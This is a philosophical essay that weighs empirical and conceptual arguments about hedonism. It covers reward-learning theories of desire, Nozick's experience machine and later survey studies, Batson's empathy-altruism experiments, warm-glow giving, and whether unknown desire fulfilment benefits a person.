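Many of an animal's values depend on signals in the brain that reinforce what it has just done. This suggests an argument for a view close to hedonism:

1. People learn what to value through reward signals in their brains.
2. If someone learned to value a thing because it produced a reward signal, she values it only as a means to that signal.
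3. So all that people ultimately want is the reward signal.

In *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), the philosopher Carolyn Morillo proposed that people want only an event in the brain's reward system for its own sake, and want everything else because of its connection with that event. She offered this as an empirical claim, drawing on experiments in which animals worked to stimulate their own brains with electricity. Her view is a form of hedonism if the reward event is a feeling of pleasure, but if people don't feel the event, then they want something that is inside their heads but is not an experience.

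The electrical experiments help her case less than they may seem to. Carruthers notes that a few human patients with a button that stimulated areas deep in their brains pressed it almost continually but showed little enjoyment. They mostly felt an urge to press it again. The current may have given them what they ultimately wanted, or it may just have made them want to press the button.

According to Behme's review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder holds that to want something to be so, for its own sake, is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. This means that representing it as true helps produce the signal that drives learning. He rejects both the hedonic theory of desire and the standard theory, which ties desire to action. On his view, if the mother's brain responds in this way to the thought that her son is well, she wants him to be well. Her desire is for his health, even though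 the signal is part of what makes it a desire.

This also gives Schroeder a way to reject hedonism. He thinks pleasure represents a person's desires being satisfied better than she expected. If so, the mother's pleasure at good news depends on her already wanting her son to be well. Unlike Butler, Schroeder can point to a brain mechanism that makes her want this, whether or not she expects any pleasure. But Morillo could reject his definition of desire. It also seems possible that someone whose brain could no longer learn from rewards would still want her son to be well.

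Premise 2 is false as a general rule under either definition. Suppose a trainer gives a dog a biscuit each time it finds a lost walker. The dog may come to search to get the biscuit, or because it enjoys finding people. Or it may have learned to run towards orange jackets, because the volunteers who pretended to be lost always wore them. The same rewards could produce any of these goals, so we can't infer the dog's goal from its training. We would have to see what it does when the biscuits stop or when the walker is wearing green.

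The reward signal also changes with an animal's needs. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt reduced the activity of dopamine neurons in rats with normal sodium levels. When the rats were short of sodium, salt produced larger peaks in dopamine activity than sugar did. It is natural to read this signal as an evaluation of salt, although Morillo could say that salt had become a better way of getting the signal.

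The same problem affects Schroeder's theory. For years, the mother has felt glad when her son was well and she knew it. Her brain could have learned from this to treat either his health or her belief that he is healthy as the reward. The hospital's lie would produce the same signal as the truth, so we can't tell from the signal which of these she wants. We learn more from how she responds to the chance of being deceived.

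### Would evolution make parents hedonists?

Sober and Wilson set out their evolutionary argument against hedonism in *Unto Others* (1998). Young children need care, so natural selection favours parents who provide it reliably. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure will help a child only if she believes both that the child needs help and that helping will make her feel better, whereas a parent who wants the child to do well for its own sake needs only the first belief. The hedonist may therefore fail to help even when she knows the child needs it. She might be too tired to expect any pleasure from getting up, or might find that blocking out the crying with earplugs makes her feel just as good.

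Sober and Wilson think selection would favour parents who both seek pleasure and care directly about their children, because one motive can work when the other fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each motive gets a parent out of bed on 90 nights out of 100, and that the two fail independently. A parent with only one motive would neglect the child on about ten nights, compared with about one for a parent with both. Sober and Wilson add that direct concern would have been easy to evolve, since even a hedonist must be able to think about whether her child is doing well. They also think it would take little extra energy.

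The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that natural selection could have made the hedonist reliable in another way. It could have given her a built-in belief that caring for her children will make her feel better, and shielded that belief from the evidence that would normally change it. Even after a hundred miserable nights, she would still get up expecting to feel better for it. Her motive would still depend on an extra belief, but that belief would almost never fail.

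This is a good reply to the claim about reliability, because nobody knows which mechanism was available to our ancestors or how often each would have failed. The two motives might also fail together, for instance when a parent is exhausted, and then having both would help less than one would expect from the invented numbers.

But Stich describes a possible kind of parent and doesn't claim that real parents are like this. If they were, we would expect them to keep predicting that helping would make them feel better, even when somebody offered them a more pleasant alternative. A parent who saves her child despite saying that she will be unhappier if she does doesn't seem to believe that helping will make her feel better. A hedonist who claims that she believes it unconsciously would need evidence besides her choice.

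## Experiments that separate what happens from what is experienced

The sister case rests on what one commenter said he would choose. Researchers have asked hundreds of people about other choices between a pleasant experience and something else they may want. The best known of these choices comes from a philosopher's thought experiment.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to suppose that neuropsychologists could stimulate their brains to give them any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank while feeling as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. She would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two. While inside, she would not know she was in a tank. In a 1989 version, she would stay for life and forget having entered.

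Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and that their refusal showed something matters to them besides experience. He suggested that they want to do things, not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make. He also imagined other machines, including a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever result its user would have produced herself. Someone who only wants a disease to be cured should be happy to use it, but someone who wants to cure the disease herself should not. Both preferences are about the world, since how a cure came about is part of the world's history.

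Most people refuse the original machine. Dan Weijers presented the 1974 version to 79 people, and 84 per cent refused it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a shorter version, which 71 per cent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

Some people refused for reasons that a hedonist can accept. Weijers asked people to explain their answers, and 34 per cent of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 per cent added something to it, such as that the machine was scary, and 9 per cent gave a hedonist reason, such as "getting out every two years would be depressing". If these groups don't overlap, setting them aside leaves 47 per cent of the refusals, or about 39 per cent of everyone asked. This minority still counts against the experience-only view, because that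 view is a claim about everyone.

A few people said they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others. In a later study by Guido Löhr, philosophers said they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. Researchers usually count these answers as mistakes, because Nozick said everyone else could plug in too. They are right to if they are asking what makes a life good for the person living it. But a man who refuses a lifetime of bliss because his girlfriend would be sad is giving the kind of reason that the experience-only view rules out, since once in the tank he would not know he had left her and so would not feel guilty.

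### Waking up in the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking participants to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. In the story, which Buscicchi (2021) quotes in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a visitor tells them that somebody plugged their brains into the machine by mistake. They can return to their real lives, or stay and forget the visit.

The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of participants chose to leave the machine when they learned nothing about their real lives. The figure was 13 per cent when Mr Smith told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

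If people refused Nozick's machine because they wanted reality, we might have expected nearly all of them to leave for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) illustrates it with an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About half of them should have ended up with the one they liked less, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

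De Brigard had only 24 students in each condition, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), so the percentages correspond to 13, 3 and 12 people. The group told nothing and the group told to expect Monaco differed by one student. When 12 out of 24 people choose an option, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

Status quo bias is a serious rival to Nozick's explanation, but it does little to help a hedonist. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life to keep her current one is not choosing the best experience. The bias helps the hedonist only if people keep their current lives because they fear that an unfamiliar one will feel worse. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, does mention risk aversion alongside status quo bias. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But the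 people they meet there are usually real, so Second Life is a poor model of a machine that has nobody else in it.

People who stay in the machine may also have motives other than pleasure. In Weijers's Trip to Reality case, you visit the real world and find that most of your friends don't exist there, and that your real father is not the man you know as Dad. If you go back to the machine, it may be for the sake of your friends. That would be a confused preference about the world, since those friends don't exist, but it is not obviously a preference for pleasant experiences.

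The prison results are less ambiguous. Most people will give up reality to avoid a miserable life, which the world-directed view allows. If they answered sincerely, the three people who chose the prison are harder for a hedonist to explain.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports a series of experiments meant to produce a less biased scenario. In the final version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents said what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

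About 55 per cent of the 82 respondents chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version. Weijers has broken the increase down into steps:

| Change to the scenario | Increase in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing distractions from Nozick's story | 16 percentage points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 percentage points |
| Having the stranger spend half his life so far in the machine | 12 percentage points |

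Only the last step deals directly with the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the change. The second step is hard to interpret. Weijers thinks people decide more rationally when they are detached from the person concerned. But a woman who sends Boris into the machine and refuses to go herself isn't necessarily irrational. She may think pleasure is best for Boris, about whom she knows little else, while wanting more than pleasure from her own life.

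The Boris case can't test the experience-only view directly, because none of the experiences in it belong to the respondent. If she wants Boris to have a good time, she already has a preference about something beyond her own experience. If she is only giving an opinion about his welfare, she may have no preference.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the machine in this case is far more enjoyable than real life. People may value reality and still think so much pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, because many more people chose to stay in the machine when real life was a prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the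 machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. The Internet Encyclopedia says this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference, and that people who were indifferent should have split about evenly between the boxes. This is a good answer, although people who have just ticked a box may feel they should defend their choice even if they were indifferent.

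A further objection, which Buscicchi calls the "freebie problem", is that Boris gives up no pleasure by living in the real world. Even a respondent who is 99 per cent sure that contact with reality adds nothing to a life therefore has reason to choose the real life. So Rowland's figure of 90 per cent doesn't measure how much people value reality, since it could reflect only a very slight suspicion that reality matters. A better test would lower the pleasure of the real life step by step, to 95 per cent of the machine's, then 90, and record where each person switched.

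### Family, friends and a pill

In 2018 Weijers again asked people about themselves. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences and no illness, and 42 per cent said that it would be best for them to accept. He made the same offer to another 101 people, but told them that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so there would be no more contact with them in reality. In this group, 68 per cent said that it would be best to accept.

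The answers differ by 26 points depending on where one's real friends are, which could reflect preferences about the world or about experience. The machine offers the same experiences in both versions, including visits from improved copies of one's friends, so people may care about where the real ones are. But real life without any family or friends would be lonely, so a hedonist would also expect more people to leave it. Weijers could have separated these explanations by replacing the missing friends with perfect impostors, so that life outside the machine felt the same in both versions.

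Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a daily pill that would make people's experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for the rest of their lives, without harming their health. Fifty-three per cent accepted the pill, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. Someone who takes the pill still sees the real world, keeps her real friends and really writes her novel, though the novel may be worse if every draft pleases her.

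If the two groups were alike, at least 24 per cent of people would take the pill but not the machine. A hedonist has to say that they expected the machine to be less pleasant, perhaps because pills are more familiar than tanks. A simpler explanation, on the world-directed view, is that the pill deprives them of much less of what they want. The Internet Encyclopedia warns against comparing the two directly, because the pill raises a different issue, whether one's feelings suit what is going on. That issue may be why 47 per cent refused the pill. A person might want to grieve at her mother's funeral because her mother has died. Or she might just want a range of feelings rather than unbroken pleasure, in which case refusing the pill would fit an experience-only view that isn't hedonist.

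Hindriks and Douven also tested a machine that would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Only 26 per cent accepted it, about the same as for the ordinary machine. By contrast, 87 per cent of people in De Brigard's prison scenario chose to stay in the machine to avoid prison. The difference suggests that it matters whether people are already in the machine, although a maximum security prison is also easier to picture than a future of unpleasant experiences.

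Löhr gave several versions of the machine story to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. Both groups answered inconsistently across the versions, the philosophers only slightly less so. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave explanations that departed from the story. Philosophical training evidently doesn't prevent either problem. But some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, since people who care about their friends as well as their own pleasure should answer differently when a version changes what happens to their friends.

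### What is left of the argument

The following table puts the results together:

| Scenario | Respondents | What they decided | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, 1974 version | 79 | Whether to plug in | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | Not given | Whether to plug in | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven's pill | Not given | Whether to take it | 53% |
| De Brigard, real life unknown | 24 | Whether to stay in | 46% |
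| De Brigard, real life in prison | 24 | Whether to stay in | 87% |
| De Brigard, real life in Monaco | 24 | Whether to stay in | 50% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | 82 | What is best for him | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | What is best for him | 10% |
| Permanent place in a machine | 140 | What is best for oneself | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | What is best for oneself | 68% |

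Nozick's argument no longer looks decisive, because the evidence does not support the claim that almost everyone prefers reality to any amount of pleasure. The share of people who choose reality varies from 13 to 90 per cent, and much of the variation comes from details that Nozick thought irrelevant.

How much status quo bias matters depends on what the argument is for. Philosophers have mostly used it to show that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. To do this, they must infer what is valuable from what people prefer, and they usually argue that most people want contact with reality because it is valuable. Status quo bias threatens this inference because it offers another explanation of the preference. Nozick insisted that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it.

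The psychological argument is shorter because it requires only that people have the preference, even if the preference is foolish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the majority's refusal in this way against psychological hedonists, who must then explain the refusal by appealing to unconscious desires for pleasure.

But the psychological argument is also more exposed to Basil Smith's objection that the people in these studies were not really facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that this is a strength, since people think more clearly when nothing is at stake, and the researchers were not trying to find out what people would do under the influence of their emotions. Anyone who does want to find that out can't use this reply. They also can't rely much on the studies that asked what would be "best" for Boris or for oneself, because a person can think the machine would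 be best for her and still not want it.

People also have trouble separating what happens from what is experienced, and their answers to a question about someone's happiness may partly concern what he is doing. Buscicchi describes a study by Sven Nyholm in which 182 undergraduates read about Richard, a doctor who is often upset by his work but finds it deeply fulfilling. In one version he treats the victims of a war, and in the other he performs experiments on prisoners in a Nazi death camp. His feelings are the same in both, but on a seven-point scale the students agreed more that he was happy when he was treating the wounded (4.63) than when he was torturing prisoners (3.54).

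### Choosing what will make you less happy

Economists also separate preferences from predicted happiness by asking people about both. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options, such as a job with reasonable hours and a better-paid one that leaves less time for sleep. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being.

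The two answers usually agreed, as hedonists and most of their opponents would expect. But a minority of people chose the option they thought would make them less happy, and their choices followed a regular pattern. After the researchers controlled for predicted happiness, people's choices still depended on how they thought the options would affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and families' happiness.

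The pattern matters because careless answers would also produce some disagreement. Somebody who hardly cares which job she gets might name one job for the first question and the other for the second. If carelessness were the only cause, the disagreements would go in each direction about equally often and would not be correlated with family happiness or status.

These reversals count against the simple hedonist claim that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. They are weaker evidence against the broader experience-only view, because a sense of purpose and a feeling of control are both experiences. Family happiness is the strongest evidence on the list. A father might take a job he expects to like less because his children will be happier in the new town. The hedonist can't explain this by the pleasure of seeing them happy, since the father should have counted that pleasure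 when he predicted his own happiness. The hedonist would have to say that the father forgot to count it, or that he was thinking of his mood at work when he answered.

Nyholm's result suggests that the survey may miss some people who choose against their feelings. If people count worthwhile work as part of happiness, some will say that a meaningful but miserable job would make them "happier", so their two answers will agree.

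The choices in this study were also hypothetical, but the same economists later surveyed American medical students who had just made a real choice by ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train. These rankings would affect several years of their lives. The students also ranked the hospitals by how happy they expected to be there, and the two rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige and location. But a student who ranks a prestigious hospital first may be accepting some unhappy years for a happier career. A hedonist could do the same, since she cares about happiness over her whole life and not just during training, which makes the survey harder to use against hedonism.

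### Taking Elaine's place

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to find out whether people ever help others for their sake. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981 as *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, female students watched on closed-circuit television as another student, Elaine, appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor, and the footage was recorded. She reacted badly to the first shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

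Batson varied how easily students could avoid watching Elaine suffer. Some had to watch only the first part of the session, which was nearly over, so they could leave if they refused to help. Others who refused would have to watch the whole session. He also varied how much empathy students were likely to feel by telling some of them that Elaine's interests and values were like their own.

If a student only wants to stop feeling distressed, she should leave when leaving is easy and help when it isn't. The students who thought Elaine was unlike them did roughly this. Most of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to take the shocks whether or not leaving was easy, which suggests that they weren't just trying to escape an unpleasant sight.

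Participants who felt for Elaine might have expected to remain distressed after they left. Someone who feels for her is more likely to keep thinking about her, so leaving would bring little relief. Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder raise this objection to Batson's design in their chapter *Altruism* (2010). The objection resembles the hedonist's reply about the soldier and the grenade.

Psychologists later tested it in a way that resembles the forgetting in the sister case. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or Psychological Escape*, had students hear an appeal from a person in need. Some believed that a memory technique would soon make them forget it, and others that they would remember it vividly. Students who felt little empathy helped less if they expected to forget, while those who felt a good deal of empathy helped in both cases. If the empathetic students who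 expected to forget really believed in the technique, they can't have been helping to spare themselves the memory.

Helpers might also be motivated by the joy of learning that the other person is better. Batson and colleagues tested this in *Empathic Joy and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1991) by telling some potential helpers that they would hear how things turned out and others that they would not. People who felt little empathy were more willing to help if they would hear the result, while those who felt more empathy didn't need this inducement.

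In further experiments, people learned how likely a person in need was to have improved, then chose whether to hear an update about her. Those who felt empathy did not become steadily keener to hear it as good news became more likely, as we would expect if empathy made them want good news. They may simply have wanted to know how she was. People can want that information without caring about her, but it would be strange to want it if they only wanted to be cheered up.

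Robert Cialdini proposed a rival explanation: empathy makes people sad, and they help to cheer themselves up. In *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?* (1987), he and his colleagues gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants had no reason to expect that helping would relieve their sadness, and they were less willing to help, even when they felt empathy. Batson's group responded with experiments in which people expected something else to cheer them up soon. Those who felt empathy still helped about as much. The two methods gave conflicting results, possibly because talk of a drug distracted people from the person who needed help.

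Cialdini later proposed that people help those they feel "one" with because they see part of themselves in them. In 1997 he and his colleagues reported that empathy no longer predicted who would help once they took this feeling of oneness into account. If he is right, some helping may not be altruistic, since the helper is in a sense looking after herself. But that doesn't mean she is helping for the sake of her own experience. However close she feels to Elaine, she knows that Elaine is getting the shocks and that she will feel them herself only if she swaps places. Oneness could therefore be a good objection to Batson's conclusion without supporting the experience-only view.

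Stich, Doris and Roedder think that Batson made real progress against several egoist explanations but did not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, designing any study that separates people's basic motives from the rest would be a serious challenge. Batson took the possible selfish motives one at a time and gave people an easier way to satisfy each. This works well against the motives he thought of, but a hedonist can suggest another, or say that different helpers had different selfish motives, so that removing one never made much difference to the total amount of helping.

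### Giving and the warm glow

The economist James Andreoni called the satisfaction people get from giving itself "warm glow." A donor may want a child to have books, or she may want the feeling of having given some. Researchers can separate these motives by changing how much other people give.

Suppose a donor has $40, and a foundation is giving $10 worth of books to a child. She adds $15, which leaves her with $25 and the child with $25 worth of books. Now the foundation increases its gift to $20, and the experimenter takes $10 from the donor to pay for the increase. If she gives $5, she and the child end up with the same amounts as before. A donor who cares only about the child's books and her own money should therefore cut her gift by $10, which economists call complete crowding out. A donor who also wants the glow of giving would get less of it from a $5 gift, so she will cut her gift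 by less than $10.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, pointed out that crowding out should depend on how much the foundation gives to begin with. The more books a child already has, the less one more book matters, but giving it may feel as good as ever. Warm glow should therefore show up mainly when others are giving a lot. An experiment that measures crowding out at only one level of giving can easily miss or exaggerate warm glow.

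One experiment matched each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation would give a fixed amount for books for that child, and only the participant could add to it. The experiment measured crowding out, which is how much participants reduced their own gifts when the foundation gave more. Crowding out was nearly complete when the foundation gave little and somewhat smaller when it gave a lot, which suggests that participants were motivated both by what the child received and by the warm glow of giving. But the warm glow was weak, and the first motive explained most of the giving.

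Crumpler and Grossman (2008) took the opposite approach in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*. They told participants that a charity would receive a fixed sum however much they gave, because the experimenters would reduce their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. A majority still gave something. Some may have wanted the warm glow of giving. Others may not have understood the arrangement, or may have given because an experimenter seemed to expect it.

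Neither experiment can show whether people care about the child or about having a pleasant belief. A donor might want the child to have $25 worth of books because she enjoys thinking of a child with plenty to read. She would enjoy that thought just as much if the foundation had paid for all the books, so she would cut her gift by the full $10, as would someone who cares only about the child. Economists call a donor a "pure altruist" if her choices depend on the total the child receives and not on who gave it, whatever her reason for caring about the total.

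### Which explanations each design excludes

The designs are strong in different places. The table assumes that participants believed what the researchers told them.

| Design | Experience-only explanation that it excludes or weakens | Best experience-only explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | People refuse because they expect reality to be more pleasant | They dislike the thought of the tank, or don't trust the machine |
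| De Brigard's reversal | None, but it weakens the claim that refusals show a wish for reality | People fear that an unfamiliar life will feel worse |
| Boris with equal happiness | People choose reality because it would make him happier | Reality is a free extra, and the choice is not about the respondent's own life |
| Pill against machine | People want pleasure and don't mind how they get it | The pill seems safer and more familiar |
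| Predicted happiness against choice | People choose whatever they expect to make them happiest | They want other experiences, such as a sense of purpose |
| Easy escape from Elaine | People help to get away from an upsetting sight | They expect to go on thinking about her |
| Expecting to forget | People help to avoid being haunted later | Refusing would feel bad at the time |
| Helping without news of the result | People help for the joy of hearing that it worked | They enjoy believing that it will work |
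| Crowding out | People give mainly for the glow of giving | They enjoy believing that the child is provided for |

The evidence is strongest against explanations that depend on later feelings, since people who expected to forget the appeal still helped, and so did people who expected no news. A hedonist can still point to feelings people have while deciding, such as the discomfort of saying no to Elaine or the pleasure of thinking about a child with new books. None of these experiments removes those feelings, but some of the feelings seem too weak to explain the results, since the discomfort of saying no would have to outweigh a series of electric shocks.

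## Preferences whose outcome the holder never learns

In the experiments on helping, some students who felt for a person in need helped her even though they expected to forget her. If she recovered, they got what they wanted without knowing it. Whether her recovery did them any good is a question about their welfare, not about what they wanted. People often connect the two with an argument like this:

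1. A student wanted the person to recover, for its own sake.
2. The person recovered.
3. Whenever someone gets what she wants for its own sake, it is good for her.
4. So the recovery was good for the student.

People also use the argument in reverse. If the student never heard of the recovery and it did her no good, it seems she can't have wanted it for its own sake and must have wanted something else, such as the satisfaction of helping. That conclusion would suit the experience-only view, but the reversed argument, like the original, depends on premise 3. Anyone who rejects that premise can say the student got what she wanted without benefiting from it.

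Premise 3 seems plausible because wanting something and benefiting from it appear to be connected. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. But this supports only the claim that a thing must appeal to a person to be good for her, not the claim that everything that appeals to her is good for her.

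### A will, a diary and a train

Tomasik imagines that a dying grandfather tells you, and nobody else, that he wants his favourite grandson to have his fortune. If you keep quiet, the law will give you some of the money, which you would donate to important charities. The grandfather trusts you and dies expecting you to pass on his wish. Tomasik gives some ordinary reasons for doing so, such as that lying is almost always a bad idea and that a society should respect dying wishes. He is also inclined to think, though he says he is not completely sure, that keeping quiet would be wrong because the grandfather wanted his grandson to have the money, and did not just want to die believing that he would.

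In Tomasik's second case, a friend leaves you alone for 15 minutes while she showers, with her diary, marked "Private - Do Not Read", in the room. You are certain that she will never find out if you read it and that reading it won't affect your friendship. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, and judges each act by its own results, might let you read it. One who judges general rules could object that snooping tends to cause harm. Tomasik thinks that someone who counts preferences about the outside world can object more simply that your friend doesn't want you to read it. He pictures such preferences as invisible strings that we break when we go against the wishes of someone who isn't there to see.

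The third case is Parfit's stranger, whose recovery Parfit hopes for but never hears about. Philosophers usually say that the two met on a train, but Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the train comes from an earlier part of Parfit's book.

The grandfather, the friend and Parfit all have preferences about the world. Theories of welfare disagree about whether the outcomes make their lives go better or worse:

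| What counts towards a person's welfare | You ignore the grandfather's wish | You read the diary | The stranger recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting anything she wants | Worse for him | Worse for her | Better for Parfit |
| Getting what she wants for her own life | No difference, unless he wanted to be the one who provided for his grandson | Worse for her | No difference |
| Only what affects her experience | No difference | No difference | No difference |

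### Counting every preference

*Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) defends the theory in the top row. In Lukas's version, getting what you want is good for you in proportion to how strongly you want it, and not getting it is bad for you to the same degree. The value of a life is the sum of these goods and harms. If Parfit's desire for the stranger's recovery has a strength of 5, the recovery adds 5 to the value of his life, and the stranger's death would subtract 5. Strictly, the combination of Parfit's wanting the recovery and its happening is good for him, rather than the recovery by itself.

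Lukas borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which Judy spends thirty years building an institution, only for it to collapse in disgrace a month before she dies. Her friends hide the news, so she never finds out. Many people would say her life went worse because of the collapse, even though she felt no different. Lukas can explain this judgment easily, because Judy didn't get what she had wanted for thirty years.

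The main objection is that people want things that seem to have nothing to do with how their own lives go. Lukas playfully claims to want people to flourish in the 29th century, the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. He accepts that, on his theory, he is better off if Napoleon did prefer blue, so he doesn't have to say which desires count. But he also has to say that if he wanted Napoleon to have preferred blue as strongly as Judy wanted her institution to survive, it would be as bad for him if Napoleon preferred another colour as the collapse was for her. Judy's thirty years of work seem to make a difference.

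If satisfied desires are good in themselves, it also becomes too easy to benefit people. Tomasik discusses an example in which we give everyone a new desire that 2 + 2 should equal 4, which on this view would improve everyone's life.

### Preferences about one's own life

Parfit considers a view he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines that he is in exile and can never hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, his life goes no worse on this theory, however much he wanted the child to live. But suppose he had worked hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up. Then he has failed at something he wanted to do with his life, and on this theory that is bad for him even though he never finds out.

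He adds that it makes no difference if the children's lives go badly only after he is dead. His death just ensures that he will never know, and the theory already treats his not knowing as irrelevant. So the grandfather's life might go worse if he had spent years saving the money to provide for his grandson, but not if he only wanted his grandson to be rich. The friend's wish for privacy counts because it is about her own life.

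Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule, counting a desire only if what the person wants could not be true at a time when she does not exist. This rules out benefits and harms after death, since the grandson can have the money whether or not his grandfather still exists.

Heathwood objects that rules like these exclude too much. Some sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want most things in their own lives, and a win seems to be a good thing in a fan's life. But the desire is about the team, so the rules exclude it. The fan might say that she wants to live the life of someone whose team wins. Parfit rejects this kind of redescription for the exile who wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, because it would make any desire count as one about our own lives.

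The objection is most convincing when the fan watches the match. If she dies at half-time with her team losing, probably fewer people would say that two late goals improved her life. So the example may show that she benefits from enjoying a win, rather than from the win itself.

### The experience requirement

Sumner (1992) argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* that something can make a person's life better or worse only if it affects her experience, directly or indirectly. Philosophers call this the experience requirement. It allows that people can want things beyond their own experience, and Sumner says most people have desires about distant times and places. But he denies that people are better off every time such a desire is fulfilled without their knowing.

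He is particularly doubtful about benefits after death. Suppose the grandson gets the money. If this benefits the grandfather when it happens, no one is left to receive the benefit. If it benefits him while he is still alive, a later event seems to have caused an earlier one.

A later event can settle a fact about an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If it rains on Friday, Monday's forecast of rain for Friday was correct, even though the rain had no effect on Monday. Similarly, what you do after your grandfather dies settles whether he had a wish that would come true.

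It isn't clear that facts like this can matter to the grandfather's welfare. Parfit says that when he cuts his own cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really changed in Confucius. Unlike Confucius, the grandfather cared about the later event, but we need premise 3 or something like it to conclude that the event was therefore good or bad for him.

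*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* raises a different doubt, about whether past desires matter to welfare at all. The 2014 article describes Rupina, who left instructions not to treat her for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Suppose she develops it, enjoys her days and no longer cares about the instructions. It is then hard to believe that letting her die of pneumonia would be good for her just because she once wanted it. Her case differs somewhat from the grandfather's, since he never stopped wanting his grandson to have the money.

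Philosophers often use the experience requirement to argue for hedonism, as *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) does. Sumner accepts the requirement but not hedonism. He thinks that people who discover that their achievements or friendships were a sham are hurt because they cared how things really were, so he rejects the view that welfare consists only of states of mind.

This reasoning is a problem for his own requirement. If your friend found out years later that you had read her diary, she would be angry that you had read it, not just that she had found out. If her anger is evidence about her welfare, as Sumner thinks it is when people discover a sham, it suggests that she was already worse off before she knew. He could reply that a person at least experiences a false friendship, whereas secretly reading the diary changes nothing in your friend's experience. Or he could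 say that you wronged her without making her life go worse. Many people will find that plausible about the diary, but it is harder to accept about Judy.

### Singer's change of mind

The philosopher Peter Singer was once a prominent defender of preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them. In 2013, Tomasik reported that Singer had moved closer to Henry Sidgwick's hedonist view and now believed that only events people consciously experience matter, although he took these to include more than raw pleasure and pain. According to Philosophize This!'s *The moral evolution of a philosopher*, Singer had started out wanting to maximise pleasure, so he was returning to something like his original view.

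On a view like this, what happens to the grandfather's money matters only because of how it affects the living. This avoids Sumner's questions about timing, but makes it harder to explain some wrongs that the victim never notices. Singer held that it is wrong to kill a person against her will even if she never realises it is happening, and Tomasik points out that this makes sense if it matters whether people actually get what they want. A hedonist can still object that the killing deprives her of future happiness. But if the rest of her life would have contained slightly more misery than happiness, and she wanted to live it anyway, the hedonist can't object to the killing for her sake.

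### Counting altruistic wishes twice

Someone who rejects premise 3 can still think that we should respect the grandfather's wish. *Hedonism, Preferentialism, and Value Bearers* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2002) describes a theory on which the things people want for their own sake are valuable. On this theory, if someone wants California's redwood forests to survive, the forests' survival adds value to the world. This value does not depend on any pleasure she would get from the news, and the survival need not be good for her.

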